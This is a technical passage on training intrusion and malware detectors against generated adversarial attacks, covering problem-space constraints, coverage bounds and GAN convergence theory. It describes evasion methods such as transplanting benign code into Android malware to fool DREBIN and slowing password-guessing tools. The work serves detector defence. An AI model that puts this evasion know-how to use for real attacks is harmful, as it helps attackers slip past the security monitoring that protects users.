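An attacker controls a program or a connection, and the detector receives features computed from it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of feature vectors the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. A mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $a$ into its features $\varphi(a)$. For software, this mapping is usually neither invertible nor differentiable, and a feature vector that fools the detector may not correspond to any program.

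Suppose a detector of password guessing uses the number of guesses, the mean delay between them and the length of the session. A recorded session has 100 guesses, one second apart, and lasts about 100 seconds. A generator that edits features directly could raise the delay to 5 seconds and leave the length at 100, but no attacker could send such a session. Anyone who really slows the tool down gets a session of about 500 seconds. In Pierazzi and colleagues' notation, the features after a series of real changes $T$ are

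$$\varphi(T(a)) = \varphi(a) + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the intended change, here 4 seconds of extra delay, and $\eta$ contains the side-effect features, here 400 seconds of extra length. Side effects follow from making the attack work, so they may make it look either more or less suspicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that designers of an attack should state. They apply equally to a generator:

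| Constraint | What it settles | Example for password guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes the attacker can make | Delays and packet padding, but not the server's replies |
| Preserved semantics | What the altered attack must still do | Submit guesses, and log in when one is right |
| Plausibility | What would pass human inspection | A session that an analyst could take for a forgetful user's |
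| Robustness to preprocessing | Which automatic steps must not undo the change | Padding that survives a proxy's clean-up |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so in practice the second constraint means that the altered tool must pass a set of tests. A developer can run it against a test server and check that it still gets in. A person may have to judge plausibility.

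They prove that a real attack can fool the detector only if some permitted change of features also fools it. They also prove the converse for cases where the attacker can turn every permitted change of features into a real one, which is roughly true of pixels and rarely true of software. An attacker who can do this for only some features can restrict the search to those.

The first theorem implies that a detector that withstands every permitted change of features also withstands the real attacks, provided the permitted changes include the side effects. For example, if the generator may raise the delay by 4 seconds but the length by only 60, the real slow attack lies outside the search space. If the limits are too loose, the detector trains on attacks that nobody can launch and may flag benign inputs for resembling them.

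Small limits on changes can also be misleading for software. Using a collection of 170,000 apps, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. They only added code, so the malicious functions stayed intact, and each new app took a few minutes on average to produce. The modified apps evaded both the malware classifier DREBIN and a version of it hardened against such attacks. They argue that a cap on the number of altered features matters less for real attacks than for attacks on feature vectors, because transplanted code brings many features with it.

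The best option is therefore for the generator to output the settings of a real tool, such as delay and padding, and for the training program to compute the features from the altered attack. If simple formulas link settings to features, gradients can still reach the generator. Otherwise, developers can mutate attacks at random and keep the ones that work, as genetic programming does, or approximate the mapping from features back to settings.

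Published work often specifies none of this. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviewed 289 publications on defensive GANs and found that 196 had a general or unspecified threat as their main condition. Readers of such papers can't tell which search space the robustness claims cover.

### How far training covers other attacks

Let $\ell(x)$ be the detector's loss on an attack $x$, with a value between 0 and 1. If it is 1 for a missed attack and 0 for a flagged one, its average over a distribution of attacks is the share missed. For generated attacks with density $p_g$ and any other attacks with density $q$,

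$$\text{error}(q)-\text{error}(p_g) = \int \ell(x)\,[q(x)-p_g(x)]\,dx \;\le\; \int_{q>p_g} [q(x)-p_g(x)]\,dx = \text{TV}(q,p_g)$$

The inequality holds because $\ell$ is at most 1 where $q$ exceeds $p_g$ and at least 0 elsewhere. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Rearranging gives the coverage bound:

$$\text{error}(q) \le \text{error}(p_g) + \text{TV}(q,p_g)$$

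If a detector misses 5% of generated attacks, and the distance between those attacks and some other attack is 0.1, the detector misses at most 15% of that other attack. At a distance of 0.95 or more, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. The detector may still catch a distant attack, but training against the generator doesn't guarantee it.

The bound also holds for mixtures of the distributions that the generator can reach. The detector's error on a mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the parts, so if it misses at most a share $e$ of the attacks from each distribution, it misses at most $e$ of the attacks from any mixture. To bound the error on a new attack, developers can therefore use the distance to the nearest mixture.

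The distance depends only on the features that the detector receives. This helps explain how a family of attacks absent from training can still be easy to catch, as distributed denial-of-service attacks were in Zaro's tests. The bound also assumes that training has found the generator's worst attacks. It gives less assurance when developers restrict the attacker, as they did for DataSentinel, a detector of malicious instructions hidden in text.

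It may seem that developers should make the search space as wide as possible. The same argument, with benign inputs of density $p_b$ in place of generated attacks, shows the price:

$$\text{detection rate}(q) \le \text{false positive rate} + \text{TV}(q,p_b)$$

If altered attacks can come within a distance of 0.3 of benign inputs on a set of features, no detector using those features can catch more than 31% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Developers' only options are to accept more false alarms, narrow the search space, or add a feature that separates the attacks from benign inputs.

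### A worked example with two features

Suppose a detector receives two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Benign inputs follow a normal distribution with mean (0, 0), and attacks follow one with mean (2, 2). In both distributions, the features are independent and each has variance 1. The detector is linear, and training gives equal weight to false positives and missed attacks.

Ordinary training puts the boundary halfway between the means, so the detector flags an input when $x_1+x_2>2$. Each mean is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ standard deviations from the boundary, so the detector misclassifies 7.9% of each class. If an attacker moves the mean of the attacks to (0, 2) or (2, 0), both of which are on the boundary, the detector catches 50% of them.

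A generator that can lower $x_1$ by up to 2 does best by moving attacks to (0, 2), where they differ from benign inputs only in $x_2$. The detector's best response is to flag inputs with $x_2>1$. This detector doesn't use $x_1$, so the generator can't do better by changing it, and the two are at equilibrium.

Next, suppose the generator can apply a total shift of 2 to either feature or split it between them. The closest it can bring the attack mean to the benign mean is (1, 1), and the best boundary against that attack is $x_1+x_2=1$. Every attack that uses the full shift has feature means that sum to 2, so the detector catches the same share of each.

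| Generator may change | Detector flags | False positives | Caught at (2, 2) | Caught at (0, 2) | Caught at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $x_1+x_2>2$ | 8% | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| $x_1$ only | $x_2>1$ | 16% | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| Either, total of 2 | $x_1+x_2>1$ | 24% | 98% | 76% | 76% |

The middle row shows the danger of a search space that omits something attackers can do. Training against changes to $x_1$ raised detection at (0, 2) by 34 percentage points and lowered it at (2, 0) by the same amount. The coverage bound is uninformative at (2, 0) because the total variation distance between the attacks at (0, 2) and (2, 0) is 0.84, and adding the 16% missed at (0, 2) brings the bound to 100%.

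The bottom row exactly meets the limit set by false positives. Attacks at (1, 1) are 0.52 away from benign inputs, and 24% plus 52% is 76%. A nonlinear detector could not improve on this worst case.

The bottom row also makes the generator look more useful than it was. Its detector is the ordinary one with a lower threshold. If an operator raises the threshold until the false positive rate is back at 7.9%, the two detectors are identical and both catch 50% of the moved attacks. At the same false positive rate, the $x_1$-only detector catches 72% at (0, 2) and 8% at (2, 0), so in that case the generator did change what the detector learned. Real detectors have many more features, and a wide search space can change their boundaries in more useful ways. But a higher detection rate after training is little evidence of a better detector unless developers compare the detectors at equal false positive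 rates.

### Realistic changes and free changes

The coverage argument suggests that training on one kind of change should help little against a very different kind. Image researchers have tested this by comparing unrestricted changes to pixels with changes that keep the image realistic. Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and this part is called the data manifold. To make realistic changes, the researchers train a generative model once on ordinary images, instead of training it against a detector, and then search its inputs with a gradient method such as PGD. These inputs, called the latent code, control properties such as shape and style.

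Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained a separate model for each class. With $\text{dec}$ as the part that turns a code $z$ into an image, and $f$ as the classifier, their search was

$$\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

An unrestricted change to a handwritten 8 typically adds what looks like random noise, while a change on the manifold might remove its tail. Using a separate model for each class also provides a check on validity, because a model of 8s should produce only 8s, but the check is only as reliable as the model.

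They ran the comparison on handwritten characters, clothing, faces, and a set of computer-drawn letters whose manifold they knew exactly. On the letters, free attacks left the manifold at almost a right angle, and the nearest point on it was nearly always the original image. Training on images changed along the manifold reduced errors on ordinary test images, especially when there were few training images, but made little difference to the success of free attacks.

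The benefit shrank on images of clothing and faces, where the generative models were less accurate. On clothing, Stutz and colleagues regained it by replacing the generative model with a search over known image transformations (shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating). The equivalent for attack detection is to search over the known settings of attack tools, which may well be safer than relying on a generative model fitted to a few hundred recorded attacks.

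In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) combined the two kinds of change. They fitted StyleGAN, a generative model of images, to photographs in ten classes and replaced each photograph with the closest image the model could produce. This gave them 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images that lie exactly on the model's manifold. They trained classifiers with PGD on pixels (up to 4 on the 0–255 scale), on latent codes, or on both, and tested them against attacks absent from training. The last column below is a mean calculated from their results for six of these attacks: fog, snow, elastic distortion, Gabor noise, JPEG compression, and pixel changes limited by their total squared size.

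| Trained on | Unaltered | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent codes | Fog | Gabor noise | Mean of six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Pixel changes | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 19.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Latent changes | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 22.4% | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 51.6% | 42.7% |

Training on pixel changes alone or latent changes alone didn't give much protection against the other kind of attack, which is consistent with the coverage argument. Results on unseen attacks were similar. Pixel training helped far more than latent training against Gabor noise, which adds a fine pattern to the pixels. Latent training helped slightly more against fog, which alters the whole scene.

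Training on both raised mean accuracy against unseen attacks by 6 points over pixel training alone. The gain was about the same on the original photographs, which do not lie exactly on the manifold, although accuracy on them under Gabor noise fell from 46.2% to 45.4%. The combined method also trains on two altered versions of each image instead of one, so part of the gain may come from the extra examples. Even the best classifier got more than half of the images wrong under these attacks.

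### Changes at several levels

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, widened the search space within a single generative model, StyleGAN, which builds an image layer by layer. In pictures of bedrooms, the top layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers determine the furniture, and the bottom layers control colours and materials. Separate noise inputs add fine detail. They altered these settings one group of layers at a time until the classifier made a mistake, and trained the classifier on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images.

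To keep out unrealistic images, they capped the search at 10 steps and discarded any image that had not fooled the classifier by then. They also checked validity by having three human judges classify each altered image. The majority chose the original class for 99.2% of 4,800 images.

The next table shows accuracy on LSUN, a set of photographs of ten types of scene. Italics mark the kind of attack used to train that classifier. Spatial attacks bend the image slightly, and perceptual attacks limit how different it looks, as measured by a neural network.

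| Trained on | Unaltered | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN changes, several levels | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | *56.7%* | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial changes | 76.3% | 3.1% | *66.0%* | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | *60.7%* | 1.7% |
| Perceptual changes | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | *30.1%* |

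Classifiers trained on narrow search spaces were the most accurate against their own attacks but mostly failed against others. The one trained on recolouring got only 0.4% right under spatial attacks. The classifier trained on StyleGAN changes was 8 to 18 points less accurate than the PGD, spatial and recolouring classifiers on the attacks each was trained on, but far more accurate than they were on other attacks. Training on StyleGAN changes also raised accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 89.5%.

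The classifier trained on perceptual changes performs closer to the one trained on StyleGAN changes than the published averages suggest. On the three attacks absent from both classifiers' training (PGD, spatial and recolouring), mean accuracy is 46.5% for the StyleGAN classifier and 43.0% for the perceptual one. The StyleGAN classifier is also much more accurate on unaltered images, but it keeps only about 52% of that accuracy under the three attacks, while the perceptual classifier keeps 59%. The results support training on a broad range of changes, but they don't show that a generative model is the best way to produce them. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) seek similar breadth by learning to generate noise, because training on several kinds of perturbation at once takes a lot of computation.

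Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a classifier with a guarantee against pixel changes below a certain total size. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 37.8% when they altered StyleGAN's noise inputs and to 21.7% when they altered its style settings. The guarantee remained valid because it didn't cover these kinds of changes.

The quality of the generated images matters too. Poursaeed and colleagues tested an earlier method that searches a GAN's noise inputs for images that one classifier gets wrong and another gets right. Training on these images reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 1.1 to 1.4 points across three datasets. The team suggests that requiring the classifiers to disagree produced poorer images.

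### Diffusion models as generators

Many recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) applies the latent search to a detector of AI-generated images. It alters the starting noise so that the finished image fools the detector, then trains the detector on the result. Training on images from each pixel attack that the researchers tried also improved generalisation, but by much less. They think this is because the full generation process produces images with the traits that a detector needs to learn. Real attackers also use image generators, so searching through one produces images close to theirs. No equally faithful generator exists for most network attacks or malware.

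Other researchers use diffusion models without changing the search space. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features during adversarial training, and finds consistent improvements across datasets. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes unseen attacks as a major challenge for traditional adversarial training, though this claim also supports the paper's case for its own rival method.

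### Choosing the space

These results suggest the following procedure for a new detector.

1. List what attackers can change in the real attack, using the four constraints. Include the side effects of each change, and get the list from people who know the attack tools.
2. Let the generator choose tool settings and compute the features from the altered attack. If that is impractical, use a mask to fix every feature that has no known real counterpart, and enforce the formulas that link the others.
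3. Start from recorded attacks and add noise to the input, so that one seed can yield several variants.
4. Decide how many false positives the operators can accept before setting the size of the changes. Then train a fresh classifier to separate benign inputs from the most heavily altered attacks. If it catches few of them at the permitted rate, look for a feature that attackers can't easily control, or narrow the space and record which attacks are now outside it.
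5. Include several different kinds of change, each with its own limit, and keep unaltered attacks in every batch. A single kind with a very loose limit is a poor substitute.
6. Run or inspect a random sample of generated attacks at intervals. If many no longer work, tighten the limits before training further.
7. Add one kind of change at a time, with at least one other kind kept out of training for testing. Compare each new detector with the previous one at the same false positive rate, and keep the wider space only if detection of the excluded kind improves without an unacceptable loss on known attacks.

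## Running the alternating updates

In the direct arrangement, where the discriminator becomes the detector, developers update the generator and discriminator in turn, holding one fixed while the other changes. Mathematical results on two-player games like this one explain why developers alternate the updates and why many also penalise the discriminator, but these results cover much simpler models than a deep detector.

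### The training loop

$L_D$ and $L_G$ below are the discriminator's and generator's losses in the direct arrangement.

1. Warm-start the detector by training it on benign inputs and recorded attacks until its detection rate on validation data stops rising. Set the weights of the generator's last layer to zero, so that it begins by returning every attack unaltered.
2. Freeze the detector. Gradients still pass through it to the generator, but its weights stay the same.
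3. Update the generator for a fixed number of steps. At each step, draw a batch of recorded attacks, alter them and lower $L_G$, including its penalty for invalid attacks.
4. Check validity. Run a fresh batch of altered attacks against a test target and discard those that no longer work. If too many fail, tighten the limits and repeat step 3.
5. Freeze the generator.
6. Update the detector for a fixed number of steps to lower $L_D$. Each batch contains benign inputs, recorded attacks and valid generated attacks, the last two labelled as attacks.
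7. At regular intervals, evaluate the detector on validation data and save both networks.
8. Return to step 2 until the stopping rule applies.

The warm start matters because the generator learns only through the detector's gradients, and an untrained detector's gradients carry no information about what makes an attack look benign. The check in step 4 keeps harmless samples from receiving attack labels, but it gives the generator no gradient, so the penalty in step 3 is still necessary.

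### A game with one number on each side

Suppose each network has a single weight. One network changes $x$ to lower $V(x,y)=xy$, and the other changes $y$ to raise it. The equilibrium is (0, 0). The gradient of $V$ is $y$ with respect to $x$ and $x$ with respect to $y$. The updates start at (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1.

In a simultaneous update, both sides use the old values:

$$x' = x-0.1y,\qquad y' = y+0.1x$$

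The first step leads to (0.9, 1.1) and the second to (0.79, 1.19). The squared distance from the equilibrium rises from 2 to 2.02 and then to 2.0402, because

$$(x-0.1y)^2+(y+0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$$

After 1,000 steps the squared distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{1000}\approx 21{,}000$, and the distance by a factor of about 145.

An alternating update uses the new $x$ to update $y$. The first step takes $x$ to 0.9 and then $y$ to $1+0.1\times0.9=1.09$. The second takes $x$ to $0.9-0.109=0.791$ and $y$ to $1.09+0.0791=1.1691$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-0.1xy$ stays constant. It is $1+1-0.1=1.9$ at the start and $0.81+1.1881-0.0981=1.9$ after one step. The pair therefore stays on an ellipse, between 1.35 and 1.41 from the equilibrium, and never converges to it.

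Now subtract a penalty of $0.05y^2$ from $V$, which changes the gradient for $y$ to $x-0.1y$. Alternating updates lead to (0.9, 1.08) and then (0.792, 1.1484). One full step is

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.1\\0.1&0.98\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has two complex eigenvalues whose product is its determinant, 0.99, so each has a modulus of $\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.995$. On average, each step multiplies the distance by that factor.

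| Updates | After 1 step | After 2 steps | Distance at start | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | (0.9, 1.1) | (0.79, 1.19) | 1.41 | 205 |
| Alternating | (0.9, 1.09) | (0.791, 1.1691) | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Alternating, with penalty | (0.9, 1.08) | (0.792, 1.1484) | 1.41 | 0.009 |

Writing the alternating update for $y$ in terms of the old values shows what alternation contributes:

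$$y' = y+0.1(x-0.1y) = y+0.1x-0.01y$$

The extra $-0.01y$ is exactly what the penalty of $0.05y^2$ would add to a simultaneous update. At this step size, alternating the updates is just enough to cancel the outward drift, so adding the explicit penalty pulls the pair inwards. If the updates are simultaneous, the pair only circles, even with the penalty.

Increasing the penalty speeds up convergence only up to a point. With alternating updates, a penalty of $y^2$ multiplies the distance by about 0.93 per step in the long run. A penalty of $5y^2$ converges more slowly, with a factor of 0.99, because $y$ then barely responds to $x$.

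Another remedy is to average the points. Without a penalty, the first 1,000 alternating points all lie at least 1.35 from the equilibrium, but their average is 0.007 away. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) studies this kind of convergence, with error proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ steps, for games that also limit what each side can choose. Averaging the weights of a deep network has no such guarantee.

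### Which GAN methods converge

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyses a GAN that reduces to nearly the same game. All the real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs a number $\theta$, and the discriminator's raw score is $\psi x$. Near the equilibrium, the objective is a constant plus a multiple of $\theta\psi$. As the generator approaches the real data, the discriminator's slope $\psi$ keeps getting steeper. It is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so it pushes the generator past them.

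The two networks keep circling even with extra discriminator steps. Mescheder and colleagues show that taking $n_g$ generator steps and $n_d$ discriminator steps per round has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt{n_g n_d}$, and the networks diverge if the resulting rate is too large. Giving the two networks different learning rates did not help in their experiments either.

They then compare whether different GAN methods converge from a start close to the equilibrium. The table gives results for the case where the real and generated samples both have a density over the whole feature space, and for the case where they may lie on a lower-dimensional surface within it.

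| Method | Density over the whole space | Lower-dimensional surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, no penalty | Yes | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) | Not always | Not always |
| WGAN-GP | Not always | Not always |
| Random noise added to all samples | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | Yes | Yes |

Attack data often belong in the right-hand column. In the password-guessing example, session length is roughly the number of guesses times the delay, so the three features lie close to a two-dimensional surface.

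A zero-centred gradient penalty discourages the discriminator from having any slope at the samples. Its two common forms are

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2$$

where $D$ is the raw score. In the one-weight GAN the slope is $\psi$, so both reduce to $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, and the penalty of $0.05y^2$ corresponds to $\gamma=0.1$. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, explains why zero is the right target: once the generator matches the data, its updates should stop, which is easiest to arrange if the discriminator is flat there. WGAN-GP instead pulls the length of the gradient towards 1, so the discriminator keeps pushing a generator that has already arrived. Even so, it has trained many good image generators, which Mescheder and colleagues leave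 to future theory to explain.

"Which Training Methods for GANs Do Actually Converge?" proves that with $R_1$ or $R_2$ and small enough learning rates, both simultaneous and alternating updates converge, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Training must start close to an equilibrium where the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator's raw score is zero on and around the data. The loss function must also be curved at zero, as the original GAN's is. The proof further assumes that equivalent settings of the weights form a smooth surface and that the discriminator can detect any small departure of the generator from the data.

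### A theorem about the end of training and a failure at the start

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one, also converges near equilibrium with either $R_1$ or $R_2$. Real training starts far from equilibrium. The paper also compares the relativistic loss with the original loss by training small networks on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits in 1,000 equally common ways.

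| Loss | Penalty | Combinations generated | Divergence from the true mix (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $R_1$ | Training diverged | – |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ | Training diverged | – |
| Original | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

With $R_1$ alone, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded, and varying $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 did not help the relativistic loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that early in training, when real and generated samples are far apart, a penalty on the real ones has little effect on the discriminator elsewhere. But Mescheder and colleagues trained several large image generators stably with $R_1$ alone, so the result depends on the networks as well as the penalty.

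Huang and colleagues then built R3GAN, a simplified image generator that uses this loss. On photographs of faces, it had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID compares the features of generated and real images, and is lower when they match better. The new loss directly accounted for little of the improvement. In a stripped-down StyleGAN2, it lowered the FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and changes to the networks then lowered the FID to 7.05 before the final tuning. The team credits the loss with making training stable enough for those changes.

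### How much faster alternation is

The game $xy$ has no curvature, so neither kind of update converges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, study games in which both do. Their main result assumes that $V$ curves upwards in $x$ and downwards in $y$, at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. It also assumes that $L$ limits how fast the gradients change. The condition number $\kappa=L/\mu$ is large when some directions are much flatter than others. For exact gradients, equal step sizes and a start near the equilibrium, they give these bounds:

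| Updates | Step size | Factor by which the distance shrinks per step | Steps for a 100-fold reduction if κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | $\mu/(2L^2)$ | $1-1/(4\kappa^2)$ | About 184,000 |
| Alternating | $1/(2L)$ | $1-1/(2\kappa)$ | About 920 |

Alternating updates work better because they allow a much larger step size. They are also near-optimal for this class of games, meaning that no comparable gradient method can reduce the number of steps by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

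Zhang and colleagues also cover games with curvature only on the maximising side, the kind a penalty on the discriminator provides. Alternating updates still converge locally if every direction of $x$ interacts with $y$. For a step size $\eta$ and curvature $\mu_y$, any complex eigenvalue then has modulus at most $\sqrt{1-\eta\mu_y}$. In the penalised example, $\eta$ and $\mu_y$ are both 0.1, so the bound is $\sqrt{0.99}$, the value calculated above.

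The result of Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, holds from any starting point. They keep the curvature on both sides and the exact gradients, but use separate condition numbers for each side, $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$, and for the interaction between them, $\kappa_{xy}$. Up to constants and a factor for the required accuracy, the number of steps grows as follows:

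$$\text{simultaneous: } \kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}^2,\qquad \text{alternating: at most } \kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}\big(\sqrt{\kappa_x}+\sqrt{\kappa_y}\big)$$

If all three condition numbers are 100, these expressions equal 10,200 and 2,200. When the interaction is weak, both methods behave much like ordinary gradient descent, and alternation has no clear advantage.

Lee and colleagues also propose Alex-GDA, which computes each side's gradient at a point slightly beyond the other side's latest position. Its expression is $\kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}$, or 300 in the same example, and it needs no more gradient calculations per round than alternation. With suitable settings, it converges on the objective $xy$ without a penalty. The table gives the mean FID for WGAN-GP when Lee and colleagues combined each scheme with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

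| Updates | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 3.97 | 45.0 | 131.2 |
| Alternating | 1.85 | 24.2 | 9.0 |
| Alex-GDA | 1.53 | 23.8 | 6.3 |

Switching from simultaneous to alternating updates gives by far the largest gain on every dataset. Alex-GDA adds a small further gain on CIFAR-10, and Lee and colleagues tuned its two additional settings for each dataset.

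### Two learning rates

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, give each network its own learning rate. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can stay close to its best response throughout. They prove that training converges to a local equilibrium, where neither network can improve by a small change of its own, under these assumptions:

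- The gradients change smoothly with the weights. This excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero.
- Both learning rates decay, slowly enough to cover any distance and fast enough to average out noise, and the generator's becomes negligible relative to the discriminator's. Rates of $n^{-0.9}$ for the generator and $n^{-0.6}$ for the discriminator at step $n$ would qualify.
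- The error from using random batches has mean zero and bounded variance.
- For each fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a local optimum that moves smoothly as the generator changes. The generator also settles if the discriminator stays at that optimum.
- The weights stay bounded.

The one-weight GAN of Mescheder and colleagues violates the fourth assumption because the discriminator has no best slope unless the generator is exactly at 0. Heusel and colleagues suggest satisfying the assumption with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

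In experiments by Heusel and colleagues, separate learning rates lowered the best FID from 20.5 to 9.5 for WGAN-GP on bedroom images, and from 37.7 to 36.9 for an older network, DCGAN, on CIFAR-10. The theorem suggests a faster discriminator, but the generator had the higher rate in the DCGAN runs, 50 times higher on photographs of celebrities. Heusel and colleagues explain that a learning rate does not directly measure how strongly one network disturbs the other. The theorem therefore supports tuning the two rates separately, but does not determine which should be larger.

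### How far the theorems reach

None of these theorems covers a deep detector in the direct arrangement. Zhang, Lee and their colleagues assume curvature that a deep network's loss lacks. They also assume a single quantity that one side lowers and the other raises, but the generator's $-\log(1-D)$ is not the negative of the discriminator's $-\lambda\log D$. Heusel and colleagues allow separate losses and random batches, but not ReLU or constant learning rates.

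Mescheder and colleagues' theorem concerns a generator that copies the data and a discriminator that ends up flat, so it is relevant to the discriminators in the augmentation and one-class arrangements. In the direct arrangement, a flat discriminator would be useless as a detector.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, study a setting closer to real networks. They prove that alternating updates from a random start reach an approximate equilibrium, with high probability, when each side is a two-layer network with smooth activations. The proof requires a loss that is curved in each network's outputs and very wide hidden layers, whose width must grow roughly as $n^3/d$ for $n$ training samples with $d$ features. Ignoring constants, 1,000 samples with 100 features would need 10 million hidden units. The proof also requires a fixed matrix linking the two networks'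 outputs, whereas a detector takes the generator's output as its input.

Two papers from 2026 return to the one-weight GAN. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* adds a penalty that ties the generator to a moving average of its earlier weights, and shows that any positive penalty strength makes the GAN converge near equilibrium. The calculation covers only very small steps, so larger learning rates could still prevent convergence. *Controlled-Minimax* uses control theory to damp the circling, and claims to remove it consistently in both the one-weight GAN and StyleGAN2-ADA, a large image generator. Neither result concerns a detector that is later deployed.

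The theory therefore supports alternating the updates and damping the discriminator, but developers still have to test whether their own training has converged.

### Steps and learning rates for a detector

In GAN theory, the discriminator usually needs to stay close to its best response. Adversarial training instead needs a strong inner maximisation, so in the direct arrangement it should be the generator that stays close to its best response. Mądry and colleagues' results with a one-step attack showed that a weak inner maximisation is dangerous.

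Heusel and colleagues warn that a generator that moves too fast drives the discriminator into new regions before the discriminator has retained what it learned in the old ones. A cautious approach is to start with one step per side, then raise the number of generator steps to two or five. Whether that is enough can be tested by freezing the detector and training the generator for ten times the usual number of steps. If detection of the generated attacks falls from 90% to 88%, the usual number is adequate, but a fall to 60% means the detector has been training against weak attacks.

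In the augmentation and one-class arrangements, the discriminator should instead be trained enough to keep up with the generator. WGAN-GP's original code for images runs five discriminator steps per generator step. Heusel and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step, with a discriminator learning rate three times the generator's, and obtained better images in the same computing time.

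Their learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.0005, a sensible range to search first. Huang and colleagues used Adam without momentum, the running average of past gradients that normally smooths its steps, because momentum can worsen the circling. They also removed batch normalisation, which rescales each sample using the others in its batch and conflicts with penalties that treat samples separately. Another reason to avoid batch normalisation is that a detector may have to judge connections one at a time.

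### Losses, sample shares and penalties

The generator can keep its loss of $-\log(1-D)$, which avoids slow learning. The relativistic loss suits the augmentation arrangement, where the generator should cover every kind of recorded attack. In the direct arrangement, the generator has no set of samples to reproduce, so the StackedMNIST results have little relevance there.

The share of generated attacks affects the false positive rate as well as robustness. Suppose an input is equally common among benign inputs, recorded attacks and generated attacks. With $\lambda=1$, the best detector gives it an attack probability of 2/3, compared with 1/2 without the generated attacks. Dividing the weights of both attack terms by $1+\lambda$ returns this probability to 1/2. Equal numbers of recorded and generated attacks are a reasonable start, and Poursaeed and colleagues used a similar split for images.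 Taking some of the generated attacks from earlier saved generators may also help, because the detector then trains against an average of past generators, but averaging is only known to work in much simpler games.

The StackedMNIST results favour applying the penalty to all the groups in the batch: benign inputs, recorded attacks and generated attacks. Developers should put the features on a common scale first. Changing a delay from seconds to milliseconds divides its gradient by 1,000 and its contribution to the penalty by a million, so the penalty would barely limit the detector's slope in that feature. A large $\gamma$ also flattens the slope that a detector needs wherever attacks and benign inputs lie close together, a problem image generators don't face. Developers should start with a small $\gamma$ and raise it only if training is unstable.

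### When to stop

The training loss is a poor guide to how close the players are to equilibrium. In the game $V = xy$ with alternating updates, $V$ swings between 1 and −0.90. It passes through 0, its value at the equilibrium, about every 16 steps, but $(x, y)$ stays at least 1.35 from the equilibrium.

A better measure is how much either side could still gain if the other stayed fixed. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use this quantity, the Nash gap, to define an approximate equilibrium:

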